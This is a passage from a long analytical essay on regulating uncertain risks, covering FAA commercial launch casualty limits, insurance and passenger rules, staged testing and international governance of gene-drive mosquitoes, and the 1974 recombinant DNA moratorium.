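2. Aircraft accidents cause about three casualties on the ground for every death, so the chance of death or injury was about 1 in 10 million.
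3. A large rocket endangers about 300,000 people near the launch site. At the airport rate, a group of that size would have 0.03 casualties a year.
4. Predictions of launch risk are much less certain than aviation statistics, so the council divides by 10, which gives 0.003 casualties a year.
5. At 30 launches a year, that allows 0.0001 per launch.

The last two steps affect the answer as much as the aviation data do. *Public Risk Criteria and Rationale for Commercial Launch and Reentry* (Wilde, 2014), an FAA official's presentation to a United Nations committee, defends an annual limit of 0.003 differently. Wilde puts the limit at about a third of the risk from aviation, instead of a tenth, and justifies holding launches to a lower risk than aviation mainly by how badly the public would react to a launch accident. The ranges had used a similar limit since 1997, so the calculation supports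 a number they had already chosen.

The comparison is between yearly totals. Wilde estimates that each airliner flight causes an average of one-millonth of a casualty on the ground, so one launch at the limit carries as much risk as 100 flights. If the 1949 promise meant that one missile would be no more dangerous than one airplane, the limit would have to be 100 times stricter.

### The change in 2016

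In 1999 the FAA limited expected casualties from debris to 30 in a million per launch. The next year it proposed applying the same limit to all hazards combined, but launch companies called this too restrictive. The FAA's *Licensing and Safety Requirements for Launch* (2002) revised the proposal, partly to ease their worries about cost. The final rule, in 2006, allowed 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gases and blast waves that travel far from the launch site, so a launch could reach a total of 90 in a million.

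In 2010, the Air Force and NASA changed their own limits to 100 in a million for all three hazards combined. The FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) applied the same limit to commercial launches. The permitted risk changed little for launches that were close to all three of the old limits, but it more than tripled for launches where nearly all the danger came from debris.

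The FAA gave several reasons for loosening the limit. By law it may regulate private launches only as far as safety requires, and it saw no reason to hold companies to a stricter limit than the Air Force and NASA used. Some commercial flights that NASA wanted to send to the International Space Station would not have met the old limit. The FAA also expected to save itself and the industry between $8.3 million and $16.7 million, mostly by handling fewer waivers.

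The Air Force had conducted more than 5,000 launches under its old limit before relaxing it, but this record is limited evidence of safety. Even if none of those launches hurt a member of the public, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 6 in 10,000 on the chance of such an injury per launch, six times the new limit. The FAA told critics that it was relying on the judgment of the Air Force and NASA, not on the number of past successes.

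The most disputed change was rounding the estimates to one significant digit, which means the FAA now treats anything up to 149 in a million as 1 in 10,000. ACTA, a launch-risk consulting firm, objected that this raised the limit by half. The FAA answered that the calculations were too uncertain for the difference to be meaningful. The Delta II rocket had failed 9 times in 227 launches, yet valid methods gave failure probabilities for its next flight that ranged from under 2 percent to over 4 percent. For a new rocket with two successes, the standard estimate was 28 percent, with about a one-in-five chance that the true figure was at least twice as high.

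The FAA was right that a third digit would be meaningless, but uncertainty is a poor reason to decide every close case in the applicant's favor, since the true risk may be higher than the estimate. ACTA suggested a limit of 0.00009, which rounding would raise to an effective limit of 95 in a million. The FAA rejected this, saying it implied too much precision, although 0.00009 also has only one significant digit.

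Blue Origin, a rocket company, wanted a limit of 1 in 1,000, ten times higher, because government ranges had sometimes accepted that much risk for their own spacecraft returning from orbit. The FAA replied that a routine limit should be stricter than what a regulator tolerates in unusual cases.

The 2016 rule also set separate risk limits for launch and reentry, so a capsule that goes up and comes back can use the 0.0001 allowance twice. ACTA pointed out that neither allowance covered a capsule that broke down in orbit and later fell to Earth uncontrolled. The FAA agreed and said the law let it license only deliberate reentries.

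### Limits for one person and for one accident

A limit on total expected casualties could still allow a few people to face a high risk. If ten people lived near a launch pad and each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of injury, the expected casualties would be exactly 0.0001. The FAA therefore also caps each person's risk at one in a million per launch. Keese and Barton's *Risk Assessment and Its Application to Flight Safety Analysis* reports that Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory, had long used the same figure for bystanders at its hazardous tests.

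Orbital Sciences, another rocket company, asked the FAA to base the individual limit on the highest risk that anyone had faced in past launches. The FAA refused because only a few launches had exceeded a risk of one in a million. It also acknowledged that one would expect no casualties in a few thousand launches at that level of risk, so the clean record does not show that a looser limit would be safe.

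An average can also hide a possible disaster. These three invented launches have the same expected casualties:

| Chance of an accident | Average casualties if it happens | Expected casualties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 1 million | 100 | 0.0001 |

Most people would consider the third launch the worst, and its probability is also the hardest to check. The FAA therefore also checks conditional expected casualties, normally against a limit of 0.001. The first launch in the table meets that limit. According to the FAA's *High Consequence Event Protection* (2021), the other two would need a flight abort system or demonstrated reliability.

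### A year of 200 launches

The FAA's limit applies to each launch, however many there are. Companies made 199 licensed launches in 2025, so 200 a year is realistic. The table shows the most harm that different limits would allow.

| Launches a year | Expected casualties per launch | Expected casualties per year | Average time per casualty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 30 in a million | 0.006 | 167 years |
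| 200 | 100 in a million | 0.02 | 50 years |
| 200 | 149 in a million | 0.03 | 34 years |
| 10,000 | 100 in a million | 1 | 1 year |

In 2014 Wilde estimated that applying the limit to all the world's space operations would result in one casualty in 50 years. American companies alone now launch often enough to reach that figure. The actual risk is probably much lower, because most launches use a mature rocket and many are well below the limit.

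The last row is more plausible than it looks. *US moves to cut more rocket launch regs* (Novelly, 2026) reports that the US government is aiming for 10,000 licensed launches a year by 2035 and plans to ease its rules further to reach that goal. At that rate, keeping the yearly total at 0.02 would require a limit of 2 in a million per launch, 50 times stricter than today's.

The growth also undermines the comparison with aircraft. The Range Commanders Council called 30 launches a year a cautious assumption because the two main ranges had recently averaged closer to 15. A range with 100 launches a year, each at the per-launch limit, would create more than three times the risk allowed by the council's annual limit. A regulator that sets a limit per operation should therefore also set a yearly total, or at least a number of operations at which it will reconsider the limit.

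### Who benefits and who chose the risk

How much risk people tolerate depends partly on what they get in return and whether they chose it. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr estimated that people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose as from those imposed on them. Many people who live under flight paths also travel by air, but far fewer of those who live under a rocket's path have any stake in the launch. People who put up with airplanes overhead may therefore not accept rockets.

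The FAA's original reasoning was open to this objection. In 1999 it said that the risk from launches should not exceed normal background risk, which it defined as the risks people *voluntarily* accept in daily life. The Range Commanders Council's *Common Risk Criteria Standards for National Test Ranges* (2023) makes a fairer comparison, using only government-regulated activities that impose involuntary risk and are vital to the United States. Aviation qualifies because it puts people on the ground at risk. The standard also explains that "acceptable" means "tolerable", a risk that a commander may take to secure some benefit.

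This deals with choice but not with benefit, since an activity that is vital to the country can be of no use to the people under it. Wilde addressed this problem by rating launches on six factors that tend to make the public angry about a risk. Launches scored badly on unequal benefits and lack of personal control, which was one reason for setting the yearly limit below the risk from aviation. Wilde also recommended the same limits for people in every country, which matters to Africans who live under the path of rockets launched from Florida.

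Other regulators include benefits in the comparison. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety goals compare nuclear power with other ways of generating electricity, which provide roughly the same benefit. Wilde also describes guidelines in Santa Barbara County, California, that limit a hazardous facility to about 0.0022 expected casualties a year unless there is substantial evidence that its benefits outweigh the danger. A developer whose facility would exceed that limit has to argue for its benefits in public, although they may still go to people other than those at risk.

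The reply only partly answers the objection. Comparing launches with another involuntary risk and adding a safety margin is a reasonable way to keep the danger small, but it does not make the arrangement fair to people who get nothing from it. For them, it matters more who pays for the damage if a rocket falls on their town.

### Insurance up to the maximum probable loss

Under a 1972 treaty, the United States must pay for damage that its launches cause on the ground in other countries, even if nobody was at fault. The government therefore has its own reason to make launch companies carry insurance. Insurers normally set prices from past claims, but the public has made almost none.

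Congress dealt with this in 1988 by dividing the losses into three layers. The company must insure itself against claims from the public up to the *maximum probable loss*, which the FAA calculates for each launch and the law caps at $500 million. The government covers claims above that, up to $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars, or about $4 billion today, if Congress approves the money. The company is responsible for anything beyond that. Congress set the government's coverage to expire but has repeatedly extended it.

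The maximum probable loss is the largest loss to the public with at least a 1 in 10 million chance of happening. In this invented example, a launch could cause three kinds of accident:

| Accident | Chance per launch | Claims | Chance × claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debris damages buildings near the site | 1 in 10,000 | $5 million | $500 |
| Debris falls on a town | 1 in 2 million | $80 million | $40 |
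| Debris hits a crowded stadium | 1 in 50 million | $2 billion | $40 |

The company must buy $80 million of insurance. It can ignore an accident involving the stadium, because the chance of one is less than 1 in 10 million. If that accident happened, the government would have to cover $1.92 billion.

On these figures, the government's promise costs taxpayers about $38 per launch, a trivial subsidy. But nobody can check a probability of 1 in 50 million, because by the rule of three that would take 150 million launches without such an accident. If the true chance were 1 in 500,000, the promise would cost them about $3,800 per launch, and the company should have bought insurance for the stadium as well.

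The size of potential claims is also uncertain. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FAA had not changed its figure of $3 million per casualty since 1988. A figure that is too low reduces the insurance a company must buy and leaves more of the loss to taxpayers.

### The Price-Anderson Act

In 1957 companies did not want to build nuclear reactors, because one accident could bankrupt them and insurers would cover only $60 million per plant. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act, which required plant owners to buy that much insurance, added $500 million of government coverage, and limited total liability to $560 million. A Brookhaven National Laboratory study published the same year estimated that the worst accident could cause up to $7 billion in property damage. Under the act, victims could have recovered at most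 8 percent of that amount.

Supporters of the liability limit argued that the nuclear industry would not exist without it, and that victims would do better with a guaranteed fund than by suing a bankrupt company. Critics called the limit a subsidy that moved the risk from plant owners to people living nearby and gave owners less reason to be careful. The Supreme Court upheld the limit in 1978, partly because Congress had promised to take further action if the fund ran out.

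In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's share with a pool to which every reactor owner must contribute after a large accident at any plant. The pool and the $500 million of insurance for each site now provide about $16 billion. The pool also gives each owner a financial reason to care how safely the others run their plants. Three Mile Island, the worst American reactor accident, cost insurers only about $71 million in claims and legal costs, so it provides little evidence about whether the fund is large enough.

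Launch companies have no such pool. A pool could reduce the burden on taxpayers, but a single company conducts most American launches, so that company would mostly be insuring itself.

### Passengers who accept the risk

Congress gives people who choose to board a commercial spacecraft less protection than people on the ground. In 2004, after the private spacecraft SpaceShipOne had reached space, Congress largely barred the FAA from writing rules to protect passengers and crew. The FAA still protects the public, and it can restrict a design or practice that has killed or seriously injured someone aboard, or nearly did.

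The law relies on informed consent instead of safety rules. The company must tell passengers in writing about the known hazards, the possibility of unknown ones and the vehicle's safety record. It must also tell them that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe. Passengers then sign a statement that they understand.

Congress meant this *learning period* to last eight years but has extended it several times, most recently in 2024. It is now due to end on January 1, 2028.

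Spaceflight companies argue that there have been too few flights, in too many kinds of vehicle, to know which rules would make passengers safer. A rule written for a capsule might be useless or harmful for a winged spacecraft, and a bad early rule could keep better designs from flying. There are also few passengers, and they choose to fly.

Critics doubt that the consent can be well informed. After 20 flights without a death, the risk of a fatal accident could still be as high as 14 percent per flight, and passengers cannot inspect the vehicle themselves. Regulators also learn little just by waiting, unless companies have to share data on their flights and near misses. In 2023 RAND recommended letting the learning period expire so that the FAA could start developing rules.

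The case for a learning period was strong in 2004, when there was almost no flight experience to learn from. That case has weakened with each extension, because the FAA could have required companies to report failures without telling them how to build a spacecraft.

### The SpaceShipTwo accident

On October 31, 2014, SpaceShipTwo broke up over California during a test flight. Scaled Composites had built it for Virgin Galactic, which planned to carry tourists. The pilots could raise the spacecraft's tail to slow its descent. The copilot unlocked the tail too early, while the craft was still speeding up, and the air forced the tail up. The copilot died and the pilot was seriously injured.

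The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, blamed Scaled Composites for failing to protect against a single human error. The company had assumed that pilots would unlock the tail at the right time. Reactor planners made a similar assumption about operators before Three Mile Island.

Rules to protect the public already required the company to analyze human errors, so the learning period did not prevent the FAA from looking for this error. But the company's analysis fell short, and the FAA waived the requirement without making sure that the company's other precautions were adequate. The board also found that FAA managers had kept some of their engineers' questions from reaching the company, partly because they thought the questions went beyond public safety. The same mistake can endanger both the public and the crew, but the learning period separated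 protection of the two, and this made the FAA's review worse.

Because of the death, the FAA could restrict the design or practice that had caused it, but it wrote no such rule. Virgin Galactic added a device to stop pilots from unlocking the tail too soon. Thirteen months after the accident, Congress extended the learning period to 2023.

The main changes the FAA proposed in November 2026 concern the public and do not change the learning period. *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules* (Ryan, 2026) reports that a broader overhaul of launch licensing is due in 2027. If Congress does not extend the learning period again, the FAA can start proposing general passenger safety rules in January 2028, but it would have to consult the public before any took effect.

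## Testing in stages when a release may spread: gene drives

When nobody can show that a technology meets the acceptable risk level, a regulator can still allow limited use and study the results. Staged licensing grants permission in steps, each allowing more exposure than the last if the evidence so far is good enough. Drug companies usually test a new medicine on a few dozen people, then a few hundred, then a few thousand, and regulators can stop the testing between stages. The FAA's drone waivers applied the same idea more loosely.

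### How large each step can be

The rule of three gives a rough guide to how fast the steps can grow. After *n* uses without an accident, the accident rate could still be as high as 3/*n*. If the next step allows *k* times as many uses, the average number of accidents in it could be as high as

(3 / *n*) × (*k* × *n*) = 3*k*

Because *n* cancels out, the worst case depends only on how large the next step is compared with everything before it. A step equal to all earlier experience could bring 3 accidents, one twice that size could bring 6, and one ten times that size could bring 30. Staging therefore suits cases where a society can absorb a few accidents, but it offers much less protection where one would be too many.

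The calculation also depends on the regulator controlling the exposure. A regulator can limit a company to treating 300 patients, but releasing 300 gene-drive mosquitoes may end up exposing a whole region, because the mosquitoes pass the gene on.

### Five phases

The US National Academies' *Gene Drives on the Horizon* (2016) adapted staged testing to this problem. It built on the World Health Organization's (WHO) 2014 plan for modified mosquitoes in general and added a preparation phase.

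| Phase | Work | Evidence needed to go on |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Preparation | Write the research plan and choose criteria for test sites | Agreed measures of success and a plan to prevent escapes |
| 1. Laboratory | Breed the organism in small cages or tanks | The gene behaves predictably over several generations, and scientists know how well carriers survive and breed |
| 2. Field research | Test in large outdoor cages, on islands, or where the organism cannot persist | Similar results in natural conditions, without unacceptable effects on other species |
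| 3. Staged release | Make a series of releases in the open | The gene spreads as predicted and has the intended effect, such as less disease |
| 4. Surveillance | Monitor after wide release | No further gate, but the results can change or end the program |

Before a project moves to the next phase, researchers and funders compare its results with the measures of success, and regulators and local communities have to agree to the move. A project with poor results can go back to an earlier phase.

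The measures of success come from a *target product profile*, a tool borrowed from drug development that lists minimum requirements. In the committee's hypothetical example, the gene must reach more than 95 percent of the target species, and the population must fall by more than 60 percent within a year. Setting such numbers before the experiments is useful because a developer who sets them afterward can choose ones that the results already meet.

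Much of the practical advice is about escapes. Laboratories can give modified insects a fluorescent marker so that staff recognize strays, and set traps in the building. They can also work with species that could not survive outdoors nearby. In field tests, researchers may need to kill the test insects with insecticide, so they should check beforehand that the insects are not resistant to it. Researchers have to start monitoring other species before a release, because a gene drive could spread too quickly for anyone to set up monitoring later. The committee acknowledged that long-term monitoring would be expensive for poorer countries, where most malaria occurs.

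In 2016 the National Academies committee found too little evidence to support any release into the environment, but it approved of laboratory work and "highly controlled field trials". It also pointed out a problem with its own approach, which is that the United States and many other countries regulate modified organisms mainly by confining them, while gene drives are meant to spread.

### From 1 percent to 90 percent in nine generations

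A short calculation shows how quickly this could happen. Let *q* be the frequency of the gene drive, meaning the share of copies of that chromosome that carry it. If mosquitoes mate at random, a share *q*² of the next generation inherits the drive from both parents, and a share 2*q*(1 − *q*) inherits it from only one.

A mosquito with two copies passes the drive to all its offspring. One with a single copy would normally pass it to half. But in a fraction *e* of cases, called the conversion efficiency, the drive copies itself onto the partner chromosome in the cells that make eggs and sperm. The mosquito then passes it to a share (1 + *e*)/2 of its offspring. The frequency in the next generation is

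*q*² + 2*q*(1 − *q*) × (1 + *e*)/2 = *q*(1 + *e*(1 − *q*))

With *e* = 0, the frequency stays at *q*, as it does for an ordinary gene that neither helps nor harms its carriers. With *e* = 0.9, the frequency of a rare drive nearly doubles each generation. The table shows two starting frequencies, which scientists would reach in a village with 10,000 wild mosquitoes by releasing about 100 or about 10 mosquitoes that each carry two copies of the drive.

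| Generation | Release of about 100 | Release of about 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 7% | 0.7% |
| 6 | 37% | 5% |
| 9 | 95% | 27% |
| 13 | over 99% | 97% |

The larger release passes 90 percent in nine generations and the smaller one in 13. A mosquito generation takes roughly a month in good conditions, so making the release ten times smaller delays the result by about four months but hardly changes it. In a drug trial, by contrast, testing a tenth as many patients means a tenth of the exposure.

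The formula leaves out several things that slow a real drive. Mosquitoes in one village rarely mate with those in another, so the gene needs time to travel. Carriers may also have fewer offspring. But a rare drive multiplies by about 1.9 in each generation before any losses, so it can still spread if its carriers leave up to 47 percent fewer offspring than other mosquitoes.

Resistance can stop a drive. Sometimes the cell repairs the cut without copying the drive and leaves a changed sequence that the drive can no longer cut. In an early design from Imperial College London, the drive spread through caged mosquitoes for a few generations, and then resistant mosquitoes gradually replaced it. The group then targeted a sequence that can hardly change without making mosquitoes infertile. In 2018 it reported that this drive, starting at a frequency of 12.5 percent, had wiped out two caged populations,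 one in 7 generations and the other in 11. But a wild population is far larger than the few hundred mosquitoes in a cage, so it has many more chances to produce a rare resistant mutation.

The committee's example profile accepts interbreeding with related species at a rate below 1 percent over 10 generations. That limit might be sensible for an ordinary gene, but it may be too loose for a gene drive. By the same formula, a drive that entered another species at a frequency of 1 percent and worked there could pass 90 percent nine generations later.

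### An earlier decision for African mosquitoes

For most modified mosquitoes, the small confined field trials in WHO's 2014 plan limit the harm from a mistake. In *Pathway to Deployment of Gene Drive Mosquitoes as a Potential Biocontrol Tool* (2018), James, Collins and colleagues considered how this plan should change for a *low-threshold* drive, which can spread from a very small number of mosquitoes. They focused on the group of African mosquitoes that includes the main carriers of malaria.

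They kept the phases but made the safety review at the end of laboratory testing a major decision point. They took this approach from biological control, in which governments import an insect to attack a pest or weed. The insect may settle permanently after one release, so regulators study what else it might eat before it leaves quarantine. Biological control is an analog hazard with a long record, and its most relevant similarity to a gene drive is that a single release may have permanent effects.

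Even a confined field trial could start the spread if mosquitoes escape. Suppose each escaped mosquito has a 5 percent chance of founding a lasting line. If 50 escape, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^50, or 92 percent. A torn net that would be a minor incident with ordinary modified mosquitoes could, with a gene drive, amount to a full release.

Regulators would have to make the most important decision with the least relevant evidence. Laboratory tests can show how reliably the drive copies itself, whether its carriers transmit other diseases and whether it works in related species, but not how far the mosquitoes fly, how they compete for mates in the wild or what happens to malaria. Regulators would have to rely on computer models and borrowed data for these questions. The first flight of a rocket presents a similar problem, but a range officer can destroy a rocket that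 goes off course.

As James and colleagues note, these mosquitoes live only in Africa, so a drive that stayed within the group would not reach other continents. But a failed experiment could still spread across a very large area containing dozens of countries.

The working group was not independent of the technology's developers. It took comments from Austin Burt and Andrea Crisanti, whose work at Imperial College led to Target Malaria's mosquitoes. The Gates Foundation, which funds Target Malaria, sent an observer. Even so, making the main decision earlier makes the developers' task harder, since they would have to satisfy regulators before they had any field results.

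### Designs that stay local

Biologists can restore a true intermediate stage by building a drive that runs out or that cannot establish itself from small numbers.

A gene drive needs an enzyme that cuts DNA and a guide molecule that leads the enzyme to the right place. In a **split drive**, scientists put the enzyme's gene apart from the guide's gene, where it passes to only half of the offspring. The guide's gene can then copy itself only in mosquitoes that also inherit the enzyme's gene. If 2 percent of mosquitoes carry the enzyme's gene, and the two genes have mixed through the population, the guide's gene becomes about 1.8 percent more common each generation instead of 90 percent. If the enzyme harms its carriers even slightly, its gene gradually disappears and the spread stops. The National Academies saw only a remote chance that the separated parts would rejoin into a complete drive.

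A **threshold drive** spreads only if it starts above a certain frequency. In the simplest version, modified mosquitoes breed normally with each other, but matings between modified and wild mosquitoes produce no surviving young. Whichever type is rarer wastes more of its matings and declines. If modified mosquitoes make up a share *q* of the population, their share in the next generation is

*q*² / (*q*² + (1 − *q*)²)

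If modified mosquitoes start at 60 percent of the population, their share rises to 69 percent, then 84 percent, then 96 percent. If they start at 10 percent, their share falls to 1.2 percent and then almost to zero. A few that fly to the next village would therefore die out there. If something went wrong, scientists could also reverse the release by adding enough wild mosquitoes to push the modified share below 50 percent.

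These designs give up much of what makes gene drives attractive. A threshold drive of this type requires releasing more modified mosquitoes than there are wild ones in every place that needs protection. A low-threshold drive could spread from a few small releases into remote and poor areas that health services can hardly serve. A regulator might reasonably ask for a local version first, even if the developer hopes to use a spreading one later. The local trial would give data on survival, mating and disease, but it would not show whether the drive remained stable over dozens of generations or hundreds of kilometers.

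Another proposal is to release a spreading drive and keep a second one, called a **reversal drive**, ready to overwrite the first drive's changes. By 2016 researchers had shown this only in the laboratory. The cutting enzyme would also stay in the population after the reversal. And the reversal drive would itself be a new gene drive with no accident record, which people would be releasing in an emergency.

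### Mosquitoes without a drive

By late 2026, nobody had released a gene-drive organism into the wild. Field trials so far have used modified mosquitoes without a gene drive, partly to prepare for gene-drive mosquitoes.

Target Malaria planned three steps in Burkina Faso: sterile male mosquitoes, then males that produce mostly sons, and only then a gene drive. In 2019 it released several thousand sterile males in the village of Bana. Male mosquitoes don't bite, and sterile ones leave no descendants, so exposure ended within weeks. The modified males didn't survive as well or travel as far as unmodified ones, which would have been hard to learn in a cage. The trial also gave regulators, villagers and field staff some practice. Critics objected that the people of Bana accepted a risk, however small, for an experiment that could not reduce malaria there.

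In August 2025, Target Malaria took the next step, releasing males of the second type in another village, Souroukoudingan, with the approval of the country's biosafety agency. Within two weeks, the military government ordered it to stop all its work in Burkina Faso and destroy its mosquitoes. The release had caused no known harm. A staged program needs political support for longer than a single large trial would, and a government can withdraw that support between any two steps, regardless of the data.

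In Djibouti the British company Oxitec began releasing modified males in 2024 against *Anopheles stephensi*, an invasive Asian mosquito that thrives in cities. Malaria there had risen from 27 reported cases in 2012 to more than 73,000 in 2020. Oxitec's males carry a gene that kills their daughters, while their sons survive and pass it on. Since half the carriers die in each generation, the frequency of the gene halves. Starting at 1 percent, it would fall to 0.002 percent after nine generations, when the gene drive in the table above would have reached 95 percent. Oxitec has to keep releasing males to maintain the effect, and the gene soon disappears if it stops. LSHTM's *New study to evaluate genetically modified mosquitoes for malaria control in Djibouti* describes research whose findings should inform larger studies. (LSHTM is the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine.)

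These trials provide little evidence about the main danger of a gene drive. Because the released mosquitoes leave no lasting descendants, researchers could observe thousands of harmless releases and still learn almost nothing about what happens when a gene persists, enters a related species or crosses a border.

Tanzanian scientists have come closest to a gene drive in Africa, but only in a secure laboratory. In December 2025 the Ifakara Health Institute and Imperial College reported that they had modified local mosquitoes to make two substances that hinder the malaria parasite. The modification worked against parasites from infected Tanzanian children. These parasites vary more than laboratory strains. The modification is a split drive, so it spreads only in mosquitoes that also have the DNA-cutting enzyme. Dickson Lwetoijera of the Ifakara institute said at a conference in June 2026 that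 the goal was mosquitoes that can no longer carry or transmit malaria, according to allAfrica's *Tanzanian Researchers Adopt Gene Drive Technology As a Promising Tool Against Malaria* (2026).

This approach, *population replacement*, leaves the mosquitoes alive, whereas Target Malaria's *population suppression* would make them scarce. Regulators need different evidence for each. Suppression raises more questions about animals that eat mosquitoes or compete with them. Replacement requires the gene to keep working for as long as malaria remains in the area, so regulators would have to watch for parasites that evolve resistance to it.

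### International decisions

A mosquito can carry a gene drive from a country that approved it into one that did not. The main forum for this problem is the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty with nearly 200 parties, not including the United States.

In 2016 more than 160 campaign groups asked the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity for a moratorium on gene drives, but the parties declined. Under an earlier decision, governments were to approve field trials of organisms made by synthetic biology only after a risk assessment. In their 2016 decision, the parties noted that this could also apply to some organisms with gene drives. The ETC Group (2016), which campaigns against the technology, published its own account of the 2016 decision for supporters.

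Campaigners tried again in 2018 and got more. In their decision, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity recognized that gene drives could do harm and that research was needed before anyone considered a release. They asked governments to consider releases, including experimental ones, only after a case-by-case risk assessment and with measures in place to limit harm. Where appropriate, governments were also to seek or obtain the consent of indigenous peoples and local communities who might be affected.

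People immediately disagreed about what this meant. In Down To Earth, an Indian environmental magazine, Jim Thomas of the ETC Group said it let local communities "step on the brakes on this exterminator technology". Legal Planet's *No Restrictive Language on Gene Drives* (2018) took the opposite view. Legal Planet's reading is closer to the text, because a government that assesses the risks, plans for them and consults the people affected can go ahead, and phrases such as "where appropriate" let it decide how much consultation is enough.

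In 2024, in Cali, Colombia, the parties welcomed voluntary guidance on assessing the risks of gene drives. The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research, which supports the research, praised the guidance for treating each case separately. *COP16* (Sirinathsinghji and Lim, 2024) called a related decision on synthetic biology "disappointingly hollow" because it did not explicitly continue a program of regular reviews to spot new technologies early. The complaint has some merit, because risk assessment usually begins when a developer applies for permission, often after settling the design.

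In October 2025, the International Union for Conservation of Nature, whose members include governments and conservation groups, narrowly voted down a moratorium on genetically engineering wild species. It adopted a policy of judging each use on its merits. The union cannot bind governments, but many conservation agencies follow its advice. The close vote showed how divided conservationists are. Some hope to use gene drives against invasive rats and mice that eat the eggs of island birds.

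The parties to the convention met again in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. Their August draft, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Synthetic biology* (2026), still contained alternative wordings for disputed points, including whether to adopt a plan for training and sharing technology or only take note of it, and whether to call the plan voluntary. The Third World Network, an advocacy group critical of the technology, reported that major differences remained. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) reports that the parties did adopt decisions on synthetic biology and on assessing the risks of modified organisms. The announcement does not mention gene drives or report a moratorium.

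### The cost of waiting

WHO estimates that malaria killed about 610,000 people in 2024, most of them young children in Africa. Bed nets, insecticides and drugs cut the rate of malaria illness in Africa by 40 percent between 2000 and 2015, but progress then stalled as mosquitoes and parasites became resistant. Rosen argues in *Mosquitoes are a choice* that the technology to eradicate mosquito-borne disease already exists and that people need the courage to use it. If a gene drive could prevent one malaria death in ten, each year of delay would lead to about 61,000 more deaths.

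This is a serious argument, but the number depends on the drive working, and nobody has tested one outdoors. If the chance of success were one in two, the expected harm from a year's delay would be half as large. The harm also depends on what is being delayed. When a government holds up a finished and effective mosquito, people die who would have lived. Extra time in the laboratory may do no harm if the design would otherwise have failed in the field and turned the public against a better one.

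Critics of gene drives reply that supporters compare a hoped-for benefit with harms that nobody can estimate. They also point out that many claims about benefits come from people with a stake in the technology, and that a mistake could be permanent. These are good reasons to demand more evidence before releasing a low-threshold drive, but much weaker reasons to stop cage experiments or releases of sterile males, which end on their own and supply some of the evidence that critics say is missing. Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos* similarly argues that African countries need evidence to weigh the benefits against the risks.

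Some critics would oppose the harmless trials anyway, because each one makes the next easier to justify. Years of work and a trained staff do create pressure to continue. Regulators can reduce that pressure by announcing in advance which results would end the program, and by leaving the decision to people whose jobs do not depend on the program.

Better evidence would not settle who has the right to consent. In the simulation that Connolly and colleagues used for Target Malaria's mosquito, scientists release the mosquito in 1 percent of the region's settlements. People in the other 99 percent would also live with the gene, some of them in countries that had not approved the release. A patient can refuse to join a drug trial, but neighboring countries would have no practical way to refuse a low-threshold drive after its first open release, so they would need to agree beforehand.

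## Pausing an activity while allowing small experiments: recombinant DNA and stratospheric geoengineering

A moratorium halts an activity for a set time or until stated conditions are met. Governments declined to impose one on gene drives. In 1974, biologists who had learned to combine DNA from different species imposed one on themselves and ended it within a year. In 2010, most of the world's governments agreed to something like a moratorium on geoengineering, and it is still in place. Both pauses allowed some experiments. The biologists could use their experiments to find out whether the danger was real, which is much harder to do for the climate.

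### The parts of a moratorium

Anyone drafting a moratorium has to decide what it halts, what may continue, who rules on doubtful cases and what ends it. Unlike a ban, a moratorium is meant to be temporary. *SRM Bans and Moratoria*, published by the solar geoengineering information service SRM360, warns that a moratorium can become a ban in practice if the conditions for lifting it are vague or impossible to meet.

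If a moratorium lasts until there is enough evidence of safety, it has to exempt the research needed to collect that evidence.

### The 1974 letter

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumors in hamsters. Other biologists asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and carried the virus's genes from person to person, and Berg postponed the experiment. By 1973 a simpler way of making recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different sources) had made such experiments possible in many laboratories.

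In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or an ability to make toxins, that they lacked in nature. The other would put DNA from tumor viruses or other animal viruses into bacteria. The signers urged caution with other animal DNA but did not ask anyone to stop using it. They wanted the pause to last until scientists understood the hazards better or could keep the new molecules from spreading. They also called for an international meeting early the next year.

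Nobody could enforce the letter, but by all accounts scientists complied. The field was small and its leaders had signed. Most American laboratories also depended on money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which the signers had asked to write guidelines.

### Asilomar and the 1976 guidelines

About 150 people, nearly all of them scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast. A few lawyers and some journalists also attended. The participants had hardly any data on the hazard. They agreed to end the pause, match the containment of each experiment to its estimated danger, and keep deferring the most dangerous work. The biologist Sydney Brenner argued for using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory, so that safety would not depend only on careful staff.

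NIH issued detailed guidelines in June 1976. Physical containment ran from P1, an ordinary laboratory with good habits, to P4, a sealed facility with airlocks. Biological containment started at EK1, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*. At EK2, no more than 1 in 100 million bacteria could keep the foreign DNA going in conditions like those outside the laboratory. EK3 required tests in animals or people to confirm that weakness. For experiments that put random pieces of a species' DNA into *E. coli*, the requirements included:

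| Source of the DNA | Containment |
|---|---|
| Bacteria that already swap genes with *E. coli* | P1 and EK1 |
| Most plants | P2 and EK1 |
| Birds, and mammals other than primates | P3 and EK2 |
| Primates | P3 and EK3, or P4 and EK2 |

The ranking was based on a guess that the more closely a species is related to humans, the more likely a virus hidden in its DNA could infect them. NIH also prohibited some work, including any release of recombinant organisms into the environment. The guidelines were binding only on research that NIH funded, though other federal agencies adopted them and companies said they would follow them voluntarily.

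### Testing the hazard

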